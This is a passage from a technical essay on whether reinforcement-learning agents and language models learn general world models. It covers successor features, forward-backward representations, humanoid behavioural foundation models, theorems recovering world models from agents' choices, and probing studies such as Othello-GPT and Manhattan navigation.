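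In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and could pick up three kinds of object on the way. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. Agents with successor features collected more than twice as much reward as an earlier method for reusing policies, which collected about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others. The second result is less impressive because the designers used the distances to all twelve targets as features, which built every future goal into the agent before it started.

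### Rewards the features can't express

The weighted sum can represent any reward if one of the features is that reward, as *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out. But the designers then have to know the reward before the agent learns its successor features.

If the lamp robot's only feature is "at the door", no weight can express a reward for a blue lamp. The closest fit, counting the four states equally, gives the door a weight of 0.5. The robot therefore goes to the door and presses forever. Starting from a door with a blue lamp, it earns 5.26 when it could have earned 10, and its value estimates would not reveal the mistake.

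*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this dependence the curse of $\phi$. Some guarantees extend to rewards that the features can't express exactly, according to *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018). But if a robot's features leave out the lamp, no guarantee can help it choose between two plans that differ only in how they affect the lamp.

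An agent can also learn its features from rewards. Some of Barreto and colleagues' agents did so on the first 20 tasks in the four rooms, and they reached good performance even sooner than agents with hand-made features that predicted the reward perfectly. This approach suits cases when later rewards resemble earlier ones, but it shares MuZero's problem that past rewards determine what the agent can represent.

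The right features aren't enough either, because each sum depends on a particular policy. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a long corridor, its only stored policy is to walk left, and one of its features is "at the right-hand end". Whichever way it steps first, it then walks left and never reaches the right-hand end, so the sum for that feature is zero. If the designers put a reward there, the robot values both directions at zero. It needs a stored policy that goes near the new goal, but it learned its stored policies for its old goals.

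### One network for many policies

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, dealt with the shortage of policies by training a single network for a family of them. In the version that *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes, the network takes a vector $z$ as an extra input and outputs $\psi(s,a,z)$. The policy for $z$ picks the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$, so $z$ is both a set of reward weights and the label of the policy that should be best for those weights. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, as this is called, the agent fits $z$ to a new reward and acts without further training.

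Somebody still has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning them together with the policies, without using any rewards. Their starting point is the successor measure $M_\pi(s,a,s',a')$, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if it starts with $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. One network, $F$, describes where the agent is going, and another, $B$, describes how a state and action can be reached. Each outputs $d$ numbers. Training aims to satisfy two conditions for every $z$:

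$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

$$M_{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')=F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the training data in which the agent takes $a'$ in $s'$. The first condition defines the policies. To meet the second, the agent picks a random $z$ and a recorded step, then adjusts the networks so that the predicted visits equal one visit to the current state and action plus the discounted visits predicted from the next state, as a Bellman equation requires.

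To get a policy for a new reward, the agent averages $B$ over its data, weighted by the reward:

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\right]$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. This works because the value of an action is the sum, over all states and actions, of the number of later visits times the reward there. Substituting the second condition into that sum gives $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$. By the first condition, the policy always takes the action that maximizes this value. No single change of action can therefore improve the policy, which makes it optimal.

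For the lamp robot, the conditions have a simple exact solution. The robot has eight state-action combinations, so let $d=8$ and let $B$ mark which combination it is given. Then $z$ is the list of eight rewards, and $F$ gives the number of visits to each combination under the best policy for that list. Although $z$ holds the goal, $F$ still has to contain the solution for every possible goal.

### Why eight numbers can't shrink to two

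A real robot has far more combinations of state and action than $d$ can cover. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact solution needs $d$ to be at least the number of these combinations, which is infinite if positions are continuous. With a smaller $d$, the errors can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. If $z$ has fewer numbers than there are combinations, some reward that isn't zero everywhere still gives $z_r=0$. The agent then values every action at zero, so the error grows in proportion to the reward.

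Touati and Ollivier acknowledge this limit. They also expect a small $d$ to keep long-range structure and blur local detail. In a maze with $d=25$, their agent often stopped right next to its goal. A lamp that changes at almost every step may be among the first details lost, since its effect on long-run visits averages out. Unlike in MuZero, which details are lost doesn't depend on an old reward.

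Designers can save capacity by giving $B$ only the information that future rewards might depend on. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, Touati and Ollivier gave $B$ only the player's position. The agent could then handle any reward based on position, even one that isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates. $F$ still received the screen, because where the player can go depends on the monsters. With $d$ around 100, the agent reached chosen positions about as often as an agent trained specifically for that task. It could also combine goals it hadn't practised together, such as reaching one place while avoiding others.

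### Results on benchmarks

Training $F$ and $B$ is circular, because the policy depends on $F$ and the correct $F$ depends on the policy. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. They also trained the method in a world with three states and three actions, where they could compute the right answers. After 100,000 updates, its predictions of future visits were still clearly wrong. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it should also change the values in a predictable way, but the method's values failed this basic check.

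Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then picks actions that improve on that policy. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one ten-millionth, but it was solving an easier problem. It improves that policy only once, so it may miss a good plan that takes several rounds of improvement to find.

It still did better than the original method in eight of ten sets of simulated control tasks, with scores 1.4 times as high on average. Zheng and colleagues also tested five other methods of zero-shot reinforcement learning:

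| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The scores in the last two rows are on a different scale from the others. No method is best everywhere. Both forward-backward methods nearly always fail with the cube, where the reward comes only at the goal.

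One of the five is *TD-JEPA* (2025), which learns its features by predicting future latent states. This makes self-prediction the main source of the agent's knowledge, whereas EfficientZero used it to supplement the reward. In theory, its policies are optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features, but in these tests TD-JEPA scored lower than one-step FB in nine of the ten sets.

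### Humanoids that take a reward as a prompt

The most ambitious uses of these methods are behavioural foundation models, single networks that can carry out many tasks without retraining. One of these, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it with forward-backward representations and about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones, and the model received extra reward for movements that looked like the recordings.

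On 45 rewards for actions such as jumping or moving forward, Meta Motivo scored on average 61% as much as agents trained separately for each reward. A larger version scored 72%. A planner with access to the real simulator did 18% better than the smaller version, but it took at least half an hour to plan 300 steps. Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds to work out $z$ and act. Meta Motivo was weaker at reaching given poses. It succeeded 48% of the time (66% for the larger version), compared with 98% for agents trained on each pose.

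*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1. People can prompt the robot with a reward for walking at a certain speed, raising its arms or sitting. Adding together the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms makes it do both. In simulation, the model's scores on reward tasks were 26% lower than those of an idealised version that had full information and always trained under the same physics, while its accuracy in copying movements was only 2.5% worse. Part of the reward-task gap may come from computing $z$ from a sample of states, since for one reward a few of the samples led to very poor behaviour.

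Neither model can respond to a reward for moving a box. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, explain that BFM-Zero's $B$ receives only the positions and movements of the robot's own body. BFM-Zero therefore can't respond to a reward for lifting a cube, just as a robot whose only feature is "at the door" can't respond to a reward for a blue lamp.

The robot could nevertheless lift the cube. Swaminathan and colleagues kept the networks unchanged and used a simulator to search for sequences of $z$ that produced the right effects. They broke each task into stages, such as getting both hands under a shutter and then lifting it, and tried 1,024 candidates for each decision. In ten runs per task, the robot opened a door while carrying a cube every time, got through the shutter seven times and crossed a hurdle three times. When they allowed retries, it completed all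 30 runs. So BFM-Zero's policies included useful movements that no one could have requested with a reward prompt. But the search relied on the simulator to predict how the cube and the door would move, because BFM-Zero had learned nothing about either.

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the box in the state. Its $B$ receives the box's position and movement and whether the hands are touching it, so a reward can depend on any of these. The robot carried a box successfully in 94.3% of trials. After falling over, it still succeeded in 89.3%, compared with 1.3% for a system that relied on a planner. These results are strong evidence that the added features work, but they don't test unforeseen goals. The training recordings included people carrying, pushing and kicking boxes, and Han and colleagues wrote separate rewards for phases such as lifting and putting down.

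### A replaceable goal, and some fixed ones

These agents are structurally separable by design, so an engineer can replace $w$ or $z$ without changing the rest of the network. *P-BFM* (2026) extends this division to a humanoid robot on uneven ground, where $z$ specifies what the robot should do and a policy that perceives the terrain selects the movements to do it.

Knowledge of the environment and the reward are not separated as cleanly as the notation suggests, because some goals aren't in $z$. Meta Motivo's training rewards human-like movement whatever the task, and BFM-Zero's also penalises things that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Changing $z$ doesn't remove these preferences from the policy. The preference for human-like movement has a visible effect. When 50 people compared videos, they found Meta Motivo's movements more natural than those of the separately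 trained agents in 83% of the reward tasks, and less natural in only 4%. Natural movement is usually welcome, but an engineer who wanted a robot to move in an inhuman way would probably have to retrain the policy.

The knowledge in $F$ is also organised by goal. $F$ predicts what will happen if the agent takes one action and then pursues the goal $z$, whereas a simulator can predict the result of any sequence of actions. If $F$ and $B$ were exact, one could work out the full dynamics from them, because values for enough different rewards determine the dynamics. BFM-Zero is far from exact, since its $z$ has 256 numbers and the full state of the body has 463.

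Separability in content depends on the data as well as the features. The formula for $z_r$ averages over the data, so a reward for something that never happened there gives $z_r=0$. A lamp robot that has never seen the lamp turn blue can't be asked for a blue lamp, even if its camera could show the colour. Touati and Ollivier leave exploration to some other method. In practice, an agent may also need to try out its own policies. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a standard forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps that a Meta Motivo agent had collected, without letting it act for itself, it did substantially worse.

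## How many goals must an agent serve before its model has to be general?

A model trained for one reward can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect that reward. Each additional reward it has to serve reduces what it can get wrong, and in a finite environment a short calculation shows when it must be accurate about everything.

### Enough rewards determine the dynamics

Take a fixed policy, and let the matrix $P$ contain the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step under that policy. If the vector $r$ lists the reward in each state, the values satisfy $v=r+\gamma Pv$, and solving for $v$ gives

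$$v=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse is Dayan's successor representation, written as a matrix.

Under a fixed policy with true transition matrix $P$, a model that uses another matrix $\tilde P$ gives the values $(I-\gamma\tilde P)^{-1}r$. Getting the values right for a single reward puts one equation on each row of $\tilde P$, which usually leaves most of the matrix free. If the model gives the right values for as many linearly independent rewards as there are states, it is right for every reward, because every other reward is a weighted sum of these. Then $(I-\gamma\tilde P)^{-1}$ equals $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, so $\tilde P = P$ as long as $\gamma$ isn't zero. Doing this for each policy that always takes the same action gives the full dynamics.

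A reward of 1 in every state is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in any model, so the agent doesn't need to include it among its goals. The lamp robot has four states, so it needs at most three rewards besides this one.

Two goals are enough for this robot. A reward for being at the door forces the model to predict position correctly under "always move" and "always press", but the model can still assign any probability to a blue lamp after each of the eight combinations of state and action. Adding a reward for a blue lamp fixes those probabilities. For example, if the robot always presses, the true value is 5.26 when the lamp is blue and 4.74 when it is red, but the frozen-lamp model gives 10 and 0. A model that gives the right values for both rewards must predict the next position and colour with certainty, and there is nothing else to predict. By the same argument, eleven rewards are enough for a robot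 with ten lamps and a button for each, although its world has 2,048 states.

In a random world, these two rewards may not be enough. Suppose every action sends the robot to the door or the bench with equal chance, and independently turns the lamp blue or red with equal chance. A model in which the lamp is always blue at the door and red at the bench would still give the right values for both rewards. Only a reward for a combination, such as a blue lamp at the door, would reveal the error.

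The differences between the rewards matter as well as their number. Suppose the second reward is 1 for the door plus 0.01 for a blue lamp. It is linearly independent of the first, but the frozen-lamp model's values for it under these two policies are off by at most 0.047, and a trained network could easily be off by that much anyway.

The argument also assumes that the agent uses one model for all the rewards. A robot with a separate model for each could leave the colour out of one and the position out of the other. A single reward can also require a general model if the set of policies is large enough to determine the dynamics, as the lamp robot's 16 deterministic policies are.

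### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The calculation assumes the agent has a model. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025; later retitled *General agents contain world models*) instead proves a result about any agent that is good at enough goals, whatever is inside it. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for a similar claim, but a policy that does the same thing in every state can satisfy that theorem.

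The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal consists of one or more sequences of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Each sub-goal has to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.25, for example, it must succeed at least 60% of the time where the best possible agent succeeds 80%. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomize its actions.

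Suppose the lamp robot's button has become unreliable and changes the colour only 70% of the time. We can find this number by giving the robot either-or goals. The robot has to press the button ten times at the door under a red lamp, returning to that situation after each try. Before the first try, it takes one action, "move" or "press", that only registers a choice. If it chooses "move", the lamp must turn blue in at most $k$ of the ten tries, and if it chooses "press", in more than $k$.

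For $k=6$, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent starts with "press". For $k=7$, "more than seven" has only a 38% chance, so it starts with "move". The switch at 7 gives an estimate of $(7-0.5)/10=0.65$, close to the true value. An agent with a failure rate of one half may pick the worse option if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could first switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

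More tries narrow this down. Each try takes two sub-goals and the opening choice takes one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the real probability of the transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate. For a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101, the limit is about 0.07 with a failure rate of zero and 0.10 with a failure rate of one half. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take a depth of 5,001 even with a perfect agent.

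For any failure rate below 1, the limit approaches zero as the depth grows. But at a given depth, an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If the button has a 1% chance of jamming, the limit at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than that probability. A perfect agent would make the same choices at this depth if jamming were impossible.

The definition requires competence at every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses far fewer. The lamp robot has 32 possible transitions (four states, two actions and four next states). With 50 tries, each transition needs about 50 either-or goals, or about 1,600 in total. This total grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a million states and ten actions would need about 500 trillion goals, though a cleverer search could reduce that somewhat.

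### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can infer an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that only pursues goals for the very next step. To act optimally, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead straight to the goal. If all actions are equally likely to do so, every choice is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choices put no limit on the probability.

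A one-step agent can still know something about the dynamics. A robot that reliably presses when someone wants the lamp to change has learned that pressing is more likely to change it than moving is, but its behaviour doesn't reveal how likely. Similarly, with a discount of zero, the values equal the immediate rewards, and the dynamics drop out of the formula.

### Recovering a model from test agents

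*General agents contain world models* also reports an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what they saw, and planned with it. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities using only the agents' choices, not their models. With goals of depth 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for agents with 10,000.

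For the most experienced agents, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 50 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031. The remaining error probably comes from the agents themselves, since they had seen each action in each state only about a hundred times.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent, but the estimates were still good. This is encouraging, because real agents are also likely to fail completely at something. But these agents were built with a model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, and gives no evidence that a model-free agent would acquire one.

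### Average performance, random actions and hidden states

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of this result for average performance. If the agent's average shortfall over all the either-or goals is small, then the average error of the recovered model is small too, even if the agent sometimes acts at random. The guarantee covers what would happen if the agent took a given action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently, because models that disagree about this can have the same transition probabilities.

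Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, kept the worst-case failure rate but also allowed random actions, which makes the estimates less precise. For a probability of 0.5 and 50 tries, the limit on the error at a failure rate of zero is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. At a failure rate of 0.4, the limits are 0.18 and 0.09. The proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that made every opening choice by tossing a coin could do half as well as the best possible agent without revealing anything.

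Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals. His either-or goals have only two branches, such as "the next try succeeds" and "the next $s$ tries all fail". Suppose the button works 30% of the time. A perfect agent prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%), but prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success. These two choices are enough to show that the button's success probability is between 0.276 and 0.318.

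These goals are simple to state, but competence at them can be practically impossible to observe. If the button works half the time, the chance of 50 failures in a row is about one in $10^{15}$. We could not measure whether an agent does at least half as well as possible at something that rare. We could only see its first choice and would have to assume it was competent.

Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds if the agent can't see the whole state, even for a lamp robot with a broken camera. Because the goals have no deadline, the robot can eventually reach any situation by moving at random, so its only real decision is the opening choice. To make that choice well, it has to know how often the button works. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real state, so that the robot can achieve a goal without noticing. If the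 goals were about what the robot observes, a blind robot could be perfect without knowing anything about the lamp.

Nayebi's results for hidden states do use goals about observations. They show that the agent's memory must distinguish two histories if the goals test for a difference in what would follow them. He adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. So adding more goals about position would never force the lamp robot to learn about the colour.

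### One goal in a changing world

An agent with a single goal can also need a broad model if its environment keeps changing. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that make one decision and know what has changed. Suppose an agent that takes an umbrella gains 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. We want to find out how likely the agent thinks rain is after someone seeds the clouds. The true probability of rain in that case is 80%.

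We tell the agent that someone will seed the clouds with probability $q$ and will otherwise make sure the day stays dry. The chance of rain is then $0.8q$, so a good agent takes the umbrella only if $q$ is above 0.625. If we see the agent switch there, we can infer that rain follows seeding with probability $0.5/0.625=0.8$. Richens and Everitt use many mixtures of this kind to recover which variables cause which, and how strongly. When the agent performs slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to the shortfall.

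This result is in one respect stronger than the one about goals. A model of the dynamics can predict two variables one step ahead without representing which causes the other at any given moment. Such a model is enough to pursue any goal in an unchanging environment, but not when someone may interfere with one of the variables. *General agents contain world models* concludes that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

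It is weaker in another respect, because it covers only variables that influence the agent's goal. An agent rewarded for being at the door could cope with any change to the lamp by ignoring it. But Richens and Everitt show that the agent could use its model of the variables that do matter to find good decisions for any other goal that depends on them. A narrow goal in a varied enough world could therefore give an agent knowledge that serves many goals, though all of them would concern the same part of the world.

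The theorem requires an agent to perform well under a very large set of changes to every variable. It also excludes decisions that affect the environment on the way to the goal, although such decisions are usual in reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that this second restriction could be removed. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions. The paper also points out that all these proofs assume an agent that is told its task or its environment. An agent that has to work this out for itself must keep the relevant information in memory.

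### Competent only in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent has one failure rate for everything. They prove that an imperfect agent can't keep any fixed failure rate at every depth if its actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If an agent succeeds at a task 95% as often as the best possible agent, its chance of succeeding 14 times in a row is at most $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, of the best possible chance. That percentage approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows.

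The 2025 theorem still holds, because it applies at a fixed goal depth. But most imperfect agents would fail more often at deeper goals. Greater depth tightens the bound on the model's error and a higher failure rate loosens it, so there is much less reason to conclude that even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one transition at a time. They test the agent with either-or goals about that transition, and if its choices fit the true probability, they certify the transition and bound the error of the agent's model there. In a maze with 625 squares, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and agents with limited experience consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When the researchers put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agents often got stuck in loops.

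This comparison isn't very surprising, because the certified transitions were the ones that the agents' models had got right. It does illustrate how an agent can look competent on long tasks with a model that is mostly wrong, provided the tasks rely on the parts it has right. Certifying a transition also requires already knowing its true probability, or having a good estimate, so the method is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning from one how an unfamiliar environment works. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, a wrong model can explain the agent's behaviour just as well as the true one.

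### Recoverable isn't the same as stored

All of these theorems are about what someone could work out from an agent's choices. They don't show where the agent keeps the information or whether it plans with it, as *General agents contain world models* acknowledges. Someone could work out the probabilities from a table listing the right opening choice for each of the lamp robot's 1,600 either-or goals, but the table doesn't predict anything by itself. Zhu remarks that even a policy can implicitly contain a model in this loose sense. The theorems therefore support separability in content for agents with enough goals, but they don't address separability in structure.

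The same goes for a robot with a separate model for each reward. None of its models has to be right about everything, but if the robot does well on every either-or goal, its choices together still reveal the dynamics.

An agent can know the probabilities even when we can't recover them from its choices, because it may plan badly. In that case, probing its activations might reveal the knowledge.

More important for MuZero, the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to an agent with one narrow goal. The original lamp robot has 16 possible deterministic policies, so learning which one it uses gives at most four bits of information. That isn't enough to determine even one probability to many decimal places. MuZero's network also outputs values and rewards, which provide more information, but only about the same reward. MuZero may still have learned a general model, but the theorem doesn't show that it must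 have.

### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

Perception researchers have a similar debate. Natural selection favors accurate perception only where it helps an animal survive and reproduce, so an animal's senses might be as task-shaped as MuZero's model. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the machine's inner workings.

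Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues defended this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compared two strategies for choosing between options when each sensation could come from several states of the world. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state for each option and compares how much those states would benefit the animal. The "fitness-only" strategy compares the average benefit over all the states that could have caused each sensation.

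Suppose one fruit smells as if it is worth 4 with probability 60% and 3 otherwise. Another smells as if it is worth 3 with probability 60% and 10 otherwise. The truth strategy picks the first fruit, because 4 is more than 3. The fitness-only strategy picks the second, because its average is 5.8 against 3.6. If the benefits and the prior probabilities are chosen at random, the theorem gives the chance that fitness-only does strictly better as at least

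$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of different sensations the animal can have. With 11 sensations this is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%.

Much of this result comes from a narrow definition of truth. The truth strategy considers only the most likely state and ignores what it knows about the others. An animal that kept all the probabilities and averaged the benefits over them would make the same choices as the fitness-only strategy, and its beliefs would be more accurate than the truth strategy's. So the theorem is a good argument that an animal with one fixed measure of benefit doesn't need an accurate picture of the world, but not that an accurate picture would put it at a disadvantage.

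Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues replied in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that animals have more than one goal. Someone may want to burn a stick or fight with it. The stick's usefulness changes with the goal but its appearance doesn't, so one unchanging perceptual system has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world disappeared as one perceptual system had to serve more independent measures of usefulness.

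Their reply, like the calculation for the lamp robot, requires that the goals be different enough and that one representation serve them all. If perception could change with the goal, it could show only dryness to someone building a fire and only thickness to someone in a fight. Real goals are also far from independent, since many of an animal's goals are ways of getting food, safety and mates. Evolution could therefore favour accurate perception of size, distance and movement, which matter to nearly all of these goals, and still leave animals blind to features that have never mattered to any of them.

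## Does training to predict text give a language model knowledge that serves any goal?

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its training loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the next token and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. The loss is zero if the model was certain of every token, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what the text really says. Developers usually go on to train the model on particular goals, but this first stage, called pretraining, involves no reward.

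Suppose a written log lists each of the lamp robot's actions, followed by the robot's position and the lamp's colour. A model that correctly represents what the button does can predict the colour after every press with zero loss. A model that gives the real colour a probability of 1/2 has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$ each time. The frozen-lamp model was good enough to find the best plan, but its loss is infinite after the first press because it gives the real colour a probability of zero.

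The same loss can also teach a model how to act. Predicting the action tokens in the log trains a policy, and predicting the tokens that describe what happened trains a world model. Zhu points out that one network and one objective are enough for both.

### What text leaves out

Next-token prediction is still selective, because the loss gives more weight to things that appear more often. If the lamp comes up once in a million tokens, guessing its colour adds only 0.0000007 to the average loss, so a model of limited size gains more from getting punctuation right. If the log lists only the robot's position, getting the lamp wrong does not raise the loss at all, just as in MuZero. The loss also rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If every writer believed that the button did nothing, the model would have to predict text saying so.

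A model can also get nearly all its predictions right without the knowledge it would need to get them all right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though its predictions don't depend on the board. Only a model that predicts the legal moves correctly in every state is certain to have the rules right.

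### A board behind the moves

Prediction can still produce a detailed model of something that never appears in the text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network was given each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, without the board or the rules. The moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so unlike AlphaZero, the network had no winning strategy to learn (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

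After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have simply memorised the games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% of the squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network. Since the probe might have computed the board itself, they also changed the activations until it read one disc as a different colour, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06 errors instead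 of 2.59. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves, and a player trying to lose could use the same representation.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello. According to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), other researchers have found similar representations in models trained on chess games, and representations of space and time in large language models.

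Most text isn't random, however. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by expert players. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong. This version trained on far fewer games than the first, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the players' goals.

### Good directions and bad maps

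Vafa and colleagues tested this more directly with routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. They trained networks on lists of turns, such as "north, north-west, east", each preceded by a starting point and a destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

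All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. But two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should also allow the same continuations. On a test of this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions.

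Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the third network and found an accurate map. Given an intersection and a turn, probes correctly predicted the network's representation of the next intersection 89% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there.

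They traced the bad directions to the network losing track of where the taxi was. This happened mostly when the taxi was still far from its destination on a long trip, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position raised the success rate from 63% to 72% in a test with many detours, so this explains only some of the failures.

The first two networks were much worse. Vafa and colleagues obtained the detour results in the table by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The last column, from Beckmann and colleagues, gives the share of intersections they could identify from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy.

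| Training routes | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

All three networks were trained with the same loss and no reward. But the first two learned only from efficient routes to a destination, which left them with a poor map of everywhere else. The random walks also supplied the most data, with 91 million routes against 31 million for the altered lengths and 3 million for the shortest routes, which probably accounts for some of the difference. People write most text in pursuit of some goal, so a language model could have a similar gap in its knowledge, though the variety of those goals should make it smaller.

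### Ellipses and forces

A network trained on plenty of varied data may still learn a way of predicting that is useless for other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet.

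The network predicted poorly after a few examples, which should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different one to the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, including a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. The same program recovered the correct law from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

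Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found one cause in how the network received its data. It read each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so it had to learn from scratch which labels stood for neighbouring places, and never fully did. Liu and colleagues built networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training to make them more robust. These learned to predict orbits well, but what they learned depended on how far back they could look:

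| Positions the network can see | Variation explained in the force | Variation explained in the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Last 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With two positions, the network had to compute the force to predict the next one. With 100, it could fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a loss based on prediction doesn't favor learning the force. But pushing the planet into a new orbit would require knowing the force.

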